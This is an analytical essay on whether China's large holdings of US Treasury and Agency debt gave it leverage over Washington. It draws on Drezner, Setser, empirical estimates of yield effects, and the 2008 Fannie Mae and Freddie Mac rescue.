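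He argued that the same method rarely works against a great power. The creditor can do only limited harm to a borrower that has other lenders. The borrower also expects more disputes, and a concession may invite the next demand, so it has reason to refuse even when giving in would do it less harm this time. To gain enough leverage to matter, the creditor must lend so much that its own fortunes depend on the borrower's.

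A creditor could get around the first difficulty by acting together with other creditors, but Drezner thought such cooperation would be hard to maintain. Setser also considered the other lenders crucial, and he worried that if China started selling, other central banks might sell too, simply to protect the value of their reserves. So he wanted Washington to agree on a joint response with its allies in advance.

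At Suez, a creditor forced a major military power to abandon an operation already under way. This is consistent with Drezner's argument, because the conditions he thought China lacked were present in 1956. Britain had no other source of money, because it needed American support for the IMF loan too. The United States had little to lose from a fall in the pound. And Britain had less reason to fear that yielding would invite endless demands, because the two countries were allies. Suez therefore shows that financial pressure can compel a major power, but only when several conditions are met.

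### Drezner's two cases

One of Drezner's case studies covers sovereign wealth funds, government funds that invest in shares and companies as well as bonds. Setser calculates that in December 2007 and January 2008, funds from China, Singapore and the Gulf put about $30 billion of new capital into American banks and brokers, as much as the largest loan the IMF had ever made to an emerging economy. China's fund put $5 billion into Morgan Stanley.

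American and European governments pressed sovereign wealth funds to disclose more about themselves and to show that they invested for profit rather than politics, even though this should have been a good moment for creditors to dictate terms if they could. In October 2008 a group of funds, including China's, published a code of conduct known as the Santiago Principles. Drezner found that China's preferences had no appreciable effect on how the United States regulated such funds. The defeat was mild because the code was voluntary, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that lenders could dictate policy to Washington.

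His other case was China's attempt to protect its investments in the United States. In March 2009, Premier Wen Jiabao said, "I am a little bit worried," and called on the United States to keep China's assets safe. American officials offered assurances but, as Morrison and Labonte show, did not change the policy that worried Beijing most. Starting that month, the Federal Reserve bought more than $2 trillion of American securities, which Chinese officials feared would weaken the dollar and raise inflation. China could not persuade its debtor to run a tighter monetary policy during a deep recession.

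The case is less clear if it includes the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which protected China's Agency bonds. The National Interest's *Nouveau Riche*, written during the crisis, cites pressure from foreign governments as a key reason for the timing of the takeover. But Washington also had strong domestic reasons to save both companies, so China may have got the rescue it wanted without causing it. The monetary policy dispute is better evidence for Drezner because the two governments wanted different things.

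### The Defense Department's answer

The defense authorization act for 2012 required the Secretary of Defense to assess the national security risk of China's holdings of federal debt, and Leon Panetta sent the assessment to Congress in July 2012. In the passage that Morrison and Labonte reproduce, the department concluded that using Treasuries to coerce the United States would have "limited effect" and would probably hurt China more. It did not consider the threat credible, so it thought the bonds gave China no way to deter the United States in peacetime, a crisis or a war.

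The City Wire's *Pentagon* quotes more of the reasoning. The department accepted that a large, sudden sale could briefly disrupt the market and raise interest rates. But it said China had few attractive places to put the money, would lose heavily as the bonds fell in price, and would damage its reputation as a reliable financial partner. It also said the Federal Reserve was "fully capable" of buying whatever China sold.

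This goes further than Drezner, who thought credit did increase China's power to deter. The disagreement is partly about different things. Drezner's main example of resistance is that China can refuse American requests because it needs no loans. The Pentagon was asking whether China could deter the United States from actions such as defending Taiwan by threatening to sell US debt.

The claim about war is the weakest part of the assessment. It rests mostly on the costs to China, and a government already at war may accept costs that would have deterred it in peacetime. Derek Scissors of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agreed that China's holdings were a "side issue" in normal times. But he expected China to attack the American bond market once a conflict started, and to accept the losses.

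CSIS's *Is it a Risk for America that China Holds So Much U.S. Debt?*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies updated in May 2026, states the empty-threat view for the present. A creditor can dictate terms only if the debtor has no other options, and many other investors want American debt. China's known holdings were about 9% of total US debt in June 2011 and have been only about 2% since September 2023. (Custody abroad probably hides some of its holdings.)

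The United States also now relies less on foreign lenders overall. They held about half of all outstanding Treasuries in mid-2012. By December 2025, they held 31% of federal debt held by the public, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The two measures differ slightly, but the difference is far too small to explain the drop.

These percentages are good evidence of how much China could sell, but weaker evidence about Setser's original worry, the flow of new loans. A lender that holds a small share of the existing debt can still matter if it is buying a large share of the new debt, as China was in 2007. By 2024, China was no longer a big net buyer of Treasuries.

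### The president's power to freeze

The United States is the debtor, but it also writes the laws that govern its bonds. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, without a prior vote in Congress, and then block property within American jurisdiction in which a foreign country has an interest. President Jimmy Carter used the act in November 1979 to freeze the assets of Iran's government and central bank. The act allows permanent confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has suffered an attack, and only against those who took part.

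The political scientist Daniel McDowell, whom Setser quotes, writes that Washington can cut a foreigner off from its dollar assets "with little more than the stroke of a Presidential pen". A freeze is also an answer to Scissors, because Washington could stop a wartime sale before China finished it.

It also weakens Drezner's premise that reserves help a country resist. Reserves help in an ordinary dispute, when the country can spend them, but in a confrontation serious enough to provoke a freeze, it may lose access to them just when it needs them.

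The debtor's power to freeze has limits, though, because a freeze, like a default, could frighten America's other lenders. Some might accept a freeze during a war over Taiwan as exceptional, but one during a tariff dispute would give them reason to ask for higher yields or buy less debt.

### Where the views part

The disagreement with the mutual-hostage view comes down to three matters of fact, on which the rival views make different predictions.

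| Point in dispute | The creditor had the leverage | The debtor had it, or the threat was empty | Each held the other hostage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from a Chinese sale, or from a halt in lending | Worse for the United States | Small for the United States, large for China | Large for both |
| Effect of fear on policy | Washington avoided angering Beijing | Washington did as it liked | Both governments held back |
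| China's ability to withdraw its stake | It could sell, or just stop adding to it | It had nowhere else to go, and Washington could freeze the bonds | It could leave only slowly or at a heavy loss |

The amount of damage a Chinese sale of Treasuries would do matters most, because both the creditor view and the hostage view fail if Greenspan was right that it would do little. The damage depends on how far yields would rise, how long they would stay high, and how much the Federal Reserve would buy.

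The effect on policy is harder to observe. China never dumped its bonds, but that proves little, because it would have kept them whether it was deterred or getting its way. The better evidence is what American officials did when they wanted something Beijing opposed, though that record is incomplete because an official who drops an idea for fear of the bond market may leave no trace of it. Setser's account of quiet pressure is therefore hard to disprove, which is a weakness as well as a strength.

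Drezner gave further reasons to think China was stuck with dollars. The euro was the only real substitute, but Europe had no single market in government debt, and the European Central Bank did not want it to take on that role. Chinese officials had suggested building on the IMF's Special Drawing Right, a unit of account based on several major currencies, but less than $400 billion of assets in that unit existed worldwide, a small fraction of China's reserves.

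That argument is strongest against a quick exit. China could reduce its exposure over many years by letting bonds mature and putting new money elsewhere, but other investors could absorb such a slow sale, so it wouldn't work as a threat. A fast sale would be threatening, but it would bring China heavy losses and might provoke a freeze. China would therefore struggle to use its bonds as a weapon while also escaping the danger of holding them.

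### How Setser changed his mind

Setser later gave up much of the argument that the creditor held the leverage. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he wrote that he and others who had speculated about China's political leverage had "over-egged the pudding", and he credited Drezner, among others, with having recognized this.

By 2024 Setser acknowledged that before the autumn of 2008 he had not appreciated how much the Federal Reserve's purchases could move the bond market. He now thought the Fed had more influence over Treasuries and Agencies than SAFE did. He had also changed his mind about sanctions. In 2008 he had expected a large net borrower to struggle to impose effective financial sanctions, because nobody relied on it for loans. After the freeze of Russia's reserves in 2022, he described China's dollar bonds as looking less like leverage and more like a hostage that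 Washington might seize in a crisis over Taiwan.

He did not fully adopt the view that only the debtor had leverage. He still thought the United States would have to adjust if new money from China stopped, and that fear of Chinese sales had influenced American policy in the summer of 2008. He concluded that both countries had potential leverage and that neither could easily use it without seriously harming itself. This is close to the mutual-hostage view, but with less at stake, since China's visible American financial assets had shrunk from 30% of its GDP in mid-2008 to less than 10% at the end of 2023.

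He had also come to suspect that China's real leverage came from its factories. He wrote that in a crisis over Taiwan, China would probably lose access to its reserves, and the United States and its allies would lose their supply of new cell phones.

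## How much damage a Chinese sale of Treasuries could do

Greenspan argued in 2004 that a foreign sale of American bonds would do the United States little harm. Economists' results since then imply that a sale of $300 billion of Treasuries would raise US yields by anything from about 0.05 to about 3.75 percentage points, depending on the method. That range runs from an ordinary day's trading to a financial crisis. The large sales of Treasuries by foreign governments in 2015–16 and March 2020 make the top of the range hard to believe, but in both periods inflation was low and the Federal Reserve was free to respond.

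### From a sale to higher borrowing costs

A large Chinese sale would push bond prices down and borrowing costs up. The cost to taxpayers would build up slowly, because the government pays the higher yield only on bonds it sells while yields are up. If yields rose by one percentage point for three months and the Treasury sold $500 billion of ten-year notes in that time, it would pay an extra $5 billion a year until the notes matured. For comparison, it paid foreigners $197.5 billion in interest in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Holdings of Federal Debt*. Investors who already own bonds would be hit sooner, because the price of a ten-year note falls by about 8% when its yield rises by one percentage point. Those who bought with borrowed money might then have to sell, which would push prices down further.

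The dollar might not fall at all. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Would Happen if China Started Selling Off Its Treasury Portfolio?*, written during the 2018 trade dispute, Setser split a Chinese exit into separate transactions. China would sell Treasuries for dollars, sell the dollars for another currency such as the euro, and then buy bonds in that currency. Setser thought only the sale of Treasuries should worry Washington. The sale of dollars would push the dollar down, which would help American exporters and give Europe a problem. (It would also make American imports more expensive, which matters more when inflation is already high.)

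Higher yields attract other buyers, which can stop a sale from doing much harm. Tabova and Warnock, who studied who buys Treasuries when the Federal Reserve cuts its own holdings, expect the replacement buyers to be private investors rather than foreign governments. Private investors care more about return than central banks do, so they need a higher yield to buy the same amount of bonds.

The other is the Federal Reserve, which pays for bonds with dollars it creates by crediting the seller's bank. Britain ran short of dollars in 1956 because it couldn't create them. Setser wrote that the Federal Reserve "can buy more than China can ever sell". It can also influence yields through its short-term interest rate. A long-term yield is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect, plus a "term premium" for tying up their money. Chinese sales would mostly raise the premium, and the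 Federal Reserve could offset that by leading investors to expect lower short-term rates. Some economists, including Michael Woodford, think large sales and purchases barely affect the premium.

### How economists have estimated the effect

The effect of foreign purchases on yields is hard to measure because each influences the other. In a panic, private investors rush into Treasuries, so yields fall and the dollar rises. Foreign central banks then have less reason to buy dollars to hold their own currencies down, and their purchases slow. Because yields and official purchases fall together, the purchases seem to lower yields less than they actually do.

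The best-known early estimate comes from Warnock and Warnock's *International Capital Flows and U.S. Interest Rates* (2009). Using data from 1984 to May 2005, they compared ten-year yields with foreign governments' purchases over the previous twelve months, controlling for the usual economic influences on yields. They concluded that the yield would have been 90 basis points higher without a year of those purchases. Setser thinks their estimate is probably on the high side. Their method also has a statistical weakness, because twelve-month totals for neighboring months share most of their data, and two slow-moving series can seem related by chance.

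Beltran, Kretchmer and colleagues (2012), in *Foreign Holdings of U.S. Treasuries and U.S. Treasury Yields*, tried to avoid both problems. They used monthly changes from 1994 to mid-2007 and looked for purchases that had some cause other than American yields. Their main example was Japan's finance ministry, which bought dollars to hold down the yen and put much of the money into Treasuries. They also used disruptions to the oil supply. They found that official purchases equal to 1% of the market lowered the five-year yield by 13.5 basis points. The market, which they defined as Treasury notes and bonds held by the public outside the Federal Reserve, was worth $2,915 billion in June 2007, so $100 billion was about 3.4% of it:

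3.43 × 13.5 ≈ 46 basis points

They estimated that selling $100 billion of Treasuries would raise yields by 40 to 60 basis points in the short run, and that cutting purchases by the same amount would have the same effect. In a second model, which let foreign private investors react to the higher yields, the long-run effect was only about 20 basis points, so other buyers would undo half or more of the initial damage.

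They could not produce a reliable estimate from China's purchases alone, so their conclusions about official buyers in general rely heavily on Japan's purchases. They also warned against applying their results to a Chinese switch into German government bonds, because that would push German yields down and lead private investors to move some of their money into Treasuries.

A more recent study, Ahmed and Rebucci's *Dollar Reserves and U.S. Yields* (2022), found a much bigger short-run effect. Purchases can affect yields, and yields can also affect purchases. To separate the two influences, Ahmed and Rebucci compared the periods before and after September 2008, when official purchases became more erratic and American yields became calmer. That change meant the two influences were present in different proportions in each period, which makes it possible to estimate them separately. The method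 works only if a purchase of a given size had the same effect in both periods. They looked for signs that the underlying relationships had changed and found none.

Ahmed and Rebucci also controlled for foreign bond yields and Federal Reserve policy, which most earlier studies had left out. They estimated that a $100 billion official sale raises the ten-year yield by 125 basis points at first. The effect halves within about six months and is still about 50 basis points after a year, though the estimates for longer periods are imprecise. In the published version (2024), they put the effect at about 100 basis points within a month and checked that estimate against the market's reaction when Japan intervened to support the yen in September 2022.

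This result is hard to reconcile with research on the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, which Ahmed and Rebucci say generally lower long-term yields by 5 to 15 basis points per $100 billion. If both figures were right, the Federal Reserve would have to buy about a trillion dollars of bonds to offset a $100 billion sale, even though buying just the bonds China sold would leave other investors with no extra bonds to absorb.

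Ahmed and Rebucci suggest that foreign money adds to American purchasing power, while the Federal Reserve only swaps one kind of asset for another. Beltran and colleagues add that investors expected the Federal Reserve's purchases to be temporary. Both differences are real, but they seem too small to explain a gap of ten times or more.

### Applying the estimates to $300 billion

Multiplying the estimated effect of a $100 billion sale by three gives an estimate for a $300 billion sale in a Treasury market the size it was in 2007, but the market is much larger now. BNP Paribas reports that foreign governments held $3,925 billion of marketable Treasuries in early 2025, 14.6% of the total, which implies a market of about $27 trillion. A $300 billion sale would have been 10% of the market that Beltran and colleagues studied, but it is about 1.1% of $27 trillion. The last column of the table adjusts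 for this growth.

| Estimate | Rise in yield if $300bn has three times the effect of $100bn | Rise adjusted for the 2025 market |
|---|---|---|
| Beltran and colleagues, short run | about 140 bp | about 15 bp |
| Beltran and colleagues, long run | 50–60 bp | about 6 bp |
| Ahmed and Rebucci, at first | 375 bp | about 250 bp |
| Ahmed and Rebucci, after a year | about 150 bp | about 100 bp |

(The adjustment probably goes a little too far for Beltran and colleagues, since the $27 trillion includes short-term bills and the Federal Reserve's own bonds, which they left out.)

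Setser used a rule of thumb from research on the Federal Reserve that purchases worth 1% of GDP lower long-term rates by about 5 basis points. A $300 billion sale is about 1% of American GDP, so it would raise yields by about 5 basis points. In 2018 he applied the rule to China's entire Treasury portfolio, then about $1.3 trillion, and got 30 basis points. He allowed for a larger effect in the short run and thought even 60 basis points would be "painful, but also ultimately bearable".

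Dilts Stedman (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, averages the main studies in *The Changing Investor Composition of U.S. Treasuries, Part 1*. If foreigners sold $141 billion of Treasuries in a month, yields would rise by an average of 57 basis points, with a range from 25 to 101. A rise of 50 basis points would be among the largest 5% of monthly changes on record. She adds that foreigners can push yields up just by not buying new bonds, as Setser argued about China in 2008.

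All these figures become less reliable as the sale gets larger. In Ahmed and Rebucci's data, the standard deviation of monthly official flows after September 2008 was 0.23% of the market. A $300 billion sale would be nearly five times that, and nobody has observed enough sales of that size to know whether the effect grows in proportion. It could grow faster, because the dealers who normally buy bonds and resell them might be unable to hold any more. It could also grow more slowly, because the Federal Reserve and buyers attracted by lower prices would be more likely to step in.

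A hostile sale, unlike ordinary reserve management, would also be a signal to other holders. They might copy China, as Setser feared, or they might decide that the sale had nothing to do with America's ability to pay and buy at lower prices.

### China's sales in 2015 and 2016

China sold a lot of Treasuries in 2015 and 2016 to support its own currency. Chinese companies and savers were moving money abroad, especially after Beijing devalued the renminbi without warning in August 2015. To slow the renminbi's fall, the central bank sold reserves for dollars and used the dollars to buy renminbi. China's reserves dropped from $3.84 trillion at the end of 2014 to $3.01 trillion at the end of 2016, partly because its holdings in other currencies lost value against the dollar.

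Setser estimates that China sold about $200 billion of Treasuries in three months at the peak of its selling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Few Words on China's Holdings of U.S. Bonds* explains that the TIC data recorded some of the sales as Belgian because China kept part of its portfolio with a custodian in Belgium.

American yields did not rise during this period. The ten-year yield was about 2.2% at the end of 2014 and 2.3% a year later, and in July 2016 it fell to a record low of about 1.4%. It ended 2016 at about 2.4%, but most of that increase came after the US presidential election in November.

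The sales may still have kept yields from falling further, since several other forces were pushing yields down. Oil prices had collapsed, investors feared a Chinese slump, and many European and Japanese government bonds had negative yields. Britain voted to leave the European Union two weeks before the record low. The Federal Reserve raised rates in December 2015 but didn't raise them again for a year. Setser thinks the falling renminbi mattered more than the bond sales, because it lowered the prices of traded goods and made inflation less likely. The dollars China sold also went to private owners, who presumably put some of them back into American assets.

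Even so, the episode is hard to reconcile with the largest estimates. Ahmed and Rebucci's initial figure implies that selling $200 billion in a quarter raised the ten-year yield by roughly two percentage points, and that the yield would have been close to zero without the sales. Investors may have anticipated some of the selling, which would have softened its effect, but probably not by that much. A rise of 20 or 30 basis points, however, could easily have gone unnoticed.

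The episode shows less about what would happen in a conflict. China was selling because its economy looked weak, and a weak Chinese economy tends to push American yields down. A sale during a war over Taiwan might instead come with shortages and rising prices, which would push yields up.

### The Federal Reserve's purchases in March 2020

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, foreign investors sold about $300 billion of Treasuries. Foreign governments and central banks sold roughly $150 billion to $200 billion of this, many because they needed dollars to support their currencies and banks. Investors usually buy Treasuries in a panic, but this time the ten-year yield rose by 64 basis points between 9 and 18 March.

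Ahmed and Rebucci attribute 56 to 80 basis points to official sales. They assumed that a third of the month's official sales took place in those ten days and applied their own estimate to that amount, so the result illustrates their method but doesn't test it. Hedge funds and mutual funds were also selling heavily to raise cash. If official sales explained the whole increase, the funds' sales must have had no effect, or other buyers must have offset them.

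The episode is better evidence of what the Federal Reserve can do. On 15 March the Fed announced that it would buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries. Yields kept rising until the 18th and then began to fall. On the 23rd the Fed removed the limit on its purchases. By the end of April it had bought well over $1 trillion, at least five times what foreign governments had sold in March and far more than China's recorded holdings today.

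The Federal Reserve had an easy decision in 2020. Inflation was below its 2% target and the economy was shutting down, so buying bonds to rescue the market was also the right way to support the economy.

### A sale during a war or an inflation

If China had dumped its Treasuries in September 2026, the Federal Reserve would have faced a harder decision, because it would have had to consider creating money to buy bonds while trying to bring inflation down. It raised its short-term rate that month to between 3.75% and 4%, its first increase since July 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). Its officials expected inflation of 3.7% for the year. The United States was at war with Iran, and *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023* (Revell, 2026) reported that high energy prices were partly to blame for the inflation.

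The Federal Reserve could have done both, at least for a while. It controls short-term rates largely through the interest it pays on banks' deposits, so it can buy long-term bonds and still keep short-term rates high. The Bank of England did something similar in autumn 2022, when British inflation was about 10%. It bought £19 billion of government bonds in under three weeks to stop forced selling by pension funds, kept raising interest rates, and sold the bonds within a few months.

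Setser argued in 2018 that a Chinese sale is easier to counter when the Federal Reserve is raising rates. If the sale pushes up long-term yields, it slows the economy, which is also what the rate increases are meant to do, so the Fed can raise short-term rates by less than planned. In 2018 the Fed could also have stopped shrinking its bond portfolio, which Setser expected to fall by $150 billion a quarter. The Treasury could also sell more short-term bills and fewer long-term bonds.

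This argument is convincing if the sale only raises yields, but weaker if it also makes inflation worse, for example because the dollar falls and imports cost more during a war that has already raised energy prices. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, has warned that people could lose faith in inflation returning to normal. If investors came to think the Federal Reserve was buying bonds to finance a war, they might demand higher yields to protect themselves, and further purchases could add to their fears.

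A lower short-term rate would not necessarily bring long-term yields down either. Between September 2024 and January 2025, the Federal Reserve cut short-term rates by 100 basis points and the ten-year yield rose by the same amount, according to Basis Point Insight's *Will The World Keep Buying US Treasuries?* (2025).

It is also uncertain how much the Federal Reserve would want to resist higher yields. Campbell (2026), in *Warsh welcomes yield spikes as 'change for the better'*, reported that in July 2026 Warsh acknowledged that giving investors less guidance might have contributed to higher market rates, but thought the Federal Reserve's greater flexibility was worth it. Brooks (2026), in *Is Kevin Warsh a Dove or a Hawk?*, believes that long-term yields are steering policy. He notes that the Treasury announced a surprise bond buyback program in August, after yields had jumped, and that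 Warsh softened his tone in October, after yields had fallen. Brooks is inferring motives from timing, but the buybacks do suggest that Washington would try to limit a rise in yields.

The bond market's fall that September gives some idea of what a fairly successful Chinese sale might cost. Calhoun (2026) reports in *The hawk Fed Chair who broke the bond market?* that the ten-year yield rose by more than half a percentage point in a month, to about 5.3%. This is close to the average effect that Dilts Stedman calculated for a $141 billion foreign sale, though Calhoun attributes the rise to the Federal Reserve's tougher line on inflation. Mortgage rates had risen by almost a percentage point since late August, and investors had lost more than $1 trillion on bonds. Calhoun estimates that banks' unrealized losses grew by $115 billion in September. These losses are serious, but far smaller than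 the damage people meant by a financial doomsday machine.

A Chinese sale on top of that would have been more dangerous, especially if other governments had joined in. Setser notes that no crisis has yet involved a coordinated move out of both Treasuries and the dollar. Foreign governments' combined holdings of Treasuries are several times China's recorded holdings. The Federal Reserve could create enough dollars to buy them all, but such purchases would be much harder to justify with inflation at 3.7% than they were in 2020.

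## Whether the debt changed either government's policy, 2005 to 2019

China never dumped its American bonds, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the balance of financial terror worked. China bought dollars to help its exporters, so it ordinarily had good reason to keep its bonds whether or not anything deterred it from selling them.

How strongly the absence of a bond sale suggests that fear restrained China depends on how likely China was to sell without that fear. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that China was afraid and that nothing held it back, and then sees five serious quarrels pass without a sale. If an unafraid China would have dumped bonds in one such quarrel out of five, it would have gone through all five without selling about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If China was afraid, it would never have sold, so the odds that it was afraid rise from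 even to about three to one. But if an unafraid China would have sold in only one quarrel out of fifty, the odds rise only to about 1.1 to one, and nobody outside Beijing knows which rate is closer to the truth.

In August 2007, Zhang Ming, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said China would not sell large amounts of dollar assets as long as the American economy had no big upheavals and there was "no serious dispute between China and the United States" (AFP, *China won't push down dollar in absence of serious dispute*, 2007). If he was right, years without a large sale may mean only that no dispute was serious enough to prompt one.

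Even clear evidence that China was afraid would not show what it feared. It might have feared losses on its bonds or an asset freeze, or expected the Federal Reserve to make selling the bonds pointless. It would also have had to worry about its exporters, even if it had owned very few bonds.

The more useful episodes are those in which one government clearly wanted something the other opposed, or in which someone proposed selling US debt. Both kinds occurred in 2008.

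### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the summer of 2008

By July 2008 falling house prices had left Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac short of capital to cover their losses. That September the two companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home mortgage debt (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015, *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*). Foreign central banks had supplied much of the money. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Too Chinese (and Russian) to fail?*, written in summer 2008, Setser estimated that these banks probably held more than $1 trillion of Agency bonds, about a fifth of the total, with China alone holding between $500 billion and $600 billion.

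The economist Nouriel Roubini wanted bondholders to accept a loss, or "haircut", in return for a government guarantee on the rest. Setser expected Beijing to see such a plan as directed at China. A 10% haircut on the $527 billion that China turned out to own would have cost it about $53 billion, or 1.3% of its GDP.

Washington feared that China would sell its Agency bonds and make the mortgage crisis worse, while Beijing feared that Washington would let it lose money on them. Paulson later wrote that Chinese losses could have caused "a huge political problem and loss of confidence in the government" in China. Setser calls this the true balance of financial terror. But a federal rescue would relieve both fears by protecting American mortgages and Chinese reserves at once, so it is hard to tell Chinese pressure from a shared interest.

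Paulson knew China's financial leaders well. He had run Goldman Sachs, which put $2.6 billion into a big Chinese state bank in 2006. In the summer of 2008 David McCormick, his under secretary for international affairs, called SAFE constantly. Paulson himself called Wang Qishan, the vice premier, and Zhou Xiaochuan, the governor of the central bank, to ask China not to sell. The Japan Times (2015) reports China's answer as "We won't sell, but we also won't buy until others begin to do so."

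This was a smaller favor than it sounds, because the companies had to keep borrowing to stay in business and would lose one of their biggest lenders if China merely stopped buying. China had added $151 billion of long-term Agency bonds to its holdings in the year to June 2008.

### Russia's reported proposal

Paulson learned of a Russian proposal to China when he went to Beijing for the Olympics that August. His first memoir of the crisis, quoted in UPI (2010), describes a "top-level approach" in which Russian officials suggested that the two countries sell big chunks of their Agency bonds to force the United States to use its emergency powers to prop up Fannie and Freddie. China declined. The memoir seems to place the approach after the start of Russia's war with Georgia, an American ally.

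Both governments later denied the story. The Dartmouth's *Paulson defends decisions in book* (2010) reports a denial from Dmitry Peskov, spokesman for Vladimir Putin, then Russia's prime minister. In HousingWire's *China denies discussing dumping US mortgage bonds*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman says China never discussed such a sale with another country, but adds that the ministry had not seen the memoir. Paulson was repeating what he had heard, and he admitted he didn't know how serious the Russians were. Moscow and Beijing had reason to deny the story whether or not it was true.

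Russia did get rid of its Agency bonds. Steil and Walker, in *The Dangers of Debt*, calculate that it sold $170 billion of them during 2008, roughly its entire holding, which Setser estimated at about $155 billion at the end of April. The figures can't show why. Many of the bonds were short-term, so Russia could have simply let most of them mature without reinvesting, and a cautious investor with no quarrel with Washington might have done the same.

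If Paulson's story is true, China's refusal is much better evidence than an ordinary year without a sale, because Beijing turned down a concrete plan. It still isn't clear that Beijing had to restrain itself. The plan's supposed purpose was to force a rescue, which China also wanted, but joining in would have driven down the price of China's own bonds to get something Washington was likely to do anyway. China also had no reason to retaliate over the war in Georgia. The refusal fits the mutual-hostage view, since China's stake gave it a reason not to harm the market, but it doesn't show what China would have done in its own dispute with Washington.

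### Whom the rescue was for

On 4 September Paulson told President George W. Bush that the government would take Fannie and Freddie by surprise. In *On the Brink*, he recalls saying that the first sound they heard would be "their heads hitting the floor". Two days later a federal regulator took control of both companies, and the Treasury promised to put up to $100 billion into each. Shareholders, including many American banks, lost most of their money, while bondholders lost nothing. Paulson then phoned Wang and Zhou to explain the decision.

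Some people thought almost immediately that China had influenced the takeover. The Washington Times (2008) called the foreign holdings "one more powerful reason" for it and quoted an observer who suspected it was the first time foreign central banks had "exercised their leverage as creditors". The journalist David Wessel thought Paulson had spared the bondholders partly because so many of them were Chinese (quoted in Future of Capitalism's *David Wessel on Fannie, Hank Paulson, and China*, 2012). Wang had told Paulson, "We want to make sure you are going to protect our financial interests."

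Setser accepts that the threat of Chinese sales, real or perceived, influenced American policy in 2008, and considers it the best example of such influence. But he argues that the rescue of Fannie and Freddie was "overdetermined", meaning that Washington had more than enough other reasons for it. China held about 7% of the companies' debt, and American financial institutions held far more. Private lenders had largely stopped turning mortgages into securities, so the American housing market depended almost entirely on the two companies. Any American government would probably have rescued them that autumn, even if China had held none of their debt.

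Wessel's claim is narrower and harder to dismiss, because Washington could have saved the companies and still made the bondholders take a loss, as Roubini wanted. Even so, domestic reasons seem enough to explain why it didn't. Fannie and Freddie needed to sell new bonds every month, which would have been difficult while they were refusing to repay the old ones in full. American firms also used Agency bonds as collateral for their own short-term loans, so imposing a loss on bondholders would have spread losses through Wall Street in the worst month of the crisis. Paulson would probably have protected the bondholders even if they had all been American.

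China's holdings more clearly affected how much effort American officials put into reassuring Beijing. Fox Business' *China Flexed its Muscles Using U.S. Treasuries*, which draws on leaked diplomatic cables, describes McCormick's two-day trip to Beijing that October. Chinese newspapers were warning of huge losses, and some Americans had suggested that bondholders might still have to take a haircut. In each meeting McCormick said that although the United States did not explicitly guarantee the companies' debt, its promise of capital "effectively did so". Small creditors don't get such visits during a financial crisis, but McCormick was explaining a policy that Washington had already adopted. The cables show no sign that SAFE got the American guarantee it had also asked about for its lending to banks.

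Paulson's background may have strengthened the effect. Setser thinks it made him unusually sensitive to Chinese concerns, so another Treasury secretary might have made fewer calls. Paulson has credited his contacts in Beijing with helping to prevent another Great Depression, but he conceded elsewhere that he couldn't "draw a straight line" from the talks he had set up with China to its restraint during the crisis.

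### What China did with its Agency bonds

Paulson praised China for "maintaining" its American securities throughout the crisis, but China's Agency holdings fell from $527 billion in June 2008 to $490 billion at the end of the year, while its reserves kept growing. The Agency holdings then dropped quickly in 2009 and 2010 before settling at around $200 billion.

Steil and Walker say that China dumped Agency bonds alongside Russia, selling nearly $50 billion of them by the end of 2008. Setser thinks China may have sold few or none, because mortgage securities shrink as homeowners repay their loans, and other bonds mature. This is plausible, since China's holdings fell 7% in six months, from $527 billion to $490 billion, and a portfolio that gets back 14% of its principal each year would shrink by that much without any sales. The year-end figure is also less reliable than the June figure, because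 the Treasury's full survey covered only mid-year holdings.

China could keep its promise not to sell and still do the mortgage market a good deal of harm, though, because not reinvesting had much the same effect as selling. China's holdings of Agency bonds had grown by about $75 billion every six months in the year to June, then fell by $37 billion in the next six months. Fannie, Freddie and the other Agencies therefore had to find other buyers for about $110 billion of bonds that China would have bought or kept at its earlier pace.

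SAFE gave a different account. On 9 October its deputy director general, Liu Jiahua, told an American diplomat that its policy on Agency bonds had not changed and that he thought its purchases had not decreased. According to U.S. Embassy Beijing's *China's SAFE Cautious about U.S. Lending* (2008), the only change he admitted was a move into shorter-term bonds, made because nobody knew what would happen to Fannie and Freddie in the long run. He also said SAFE did not want to do anything that would undermine confidence in the companies. Steady purchases are hard to reconcile with shrinking holdings, unless China stopped buying soon after the meeting or bought mostly short-term bonds that the figures leave out.

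Steil and Walker go further and argue that the foreign sales helped force the September takeover. Agency yields did rise sharply relative to Treasury yields, which forced American firms to put up more collateral for their loans. But Fannie and Freddie were also losing money on mortgages, and those losses would have required a rescue sooner or later. Russia's sales in 2008 were also several times larger than any Chinese sales, so if foreign selling hastened the takeover, most of the pressure came from Russia.

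Other Chinese investors were quicker to withdraw their money. After Lehman Brothers failed in mid-September, McCormick told Paulson, "The Chinese are moving their money." Chinese banks were pulling large sums out of American money market funds and cutting back their overnight lending. China's sovereign wealth fund had $5 billion in one fund that had lent to Lehman and could no longer repay its investors in full. Zhou told the Americans that nobody had coordinated the withdrawals and that the authorities would give the banks "some guidance". The banks reversed course soon afterward.

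This is the best evidence that Paulson's calls made a practical difference. It is also a warning against treating China as one investor with one strategy. The money that alarmed Washington most that week belonged to frightened institutions trying to protect themselves, and the Chinese government helped calm them. (Washington had guaranteed the money market funds by then, which must have helped as well.)

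The phone calls did not keep China in the Agency market. Setser writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Rising Holdings of U.S. Agency Bonds* that even the rescue failed to reassure the big central banks. They kept selling their Agency bonds or letting them mature without replacing them, so the Federal Reserve had to start buying Agency bonds itself. Its first large-scale purchase program, in 2009 and 2010, focused much more on Agency bonds than on Treasuries.

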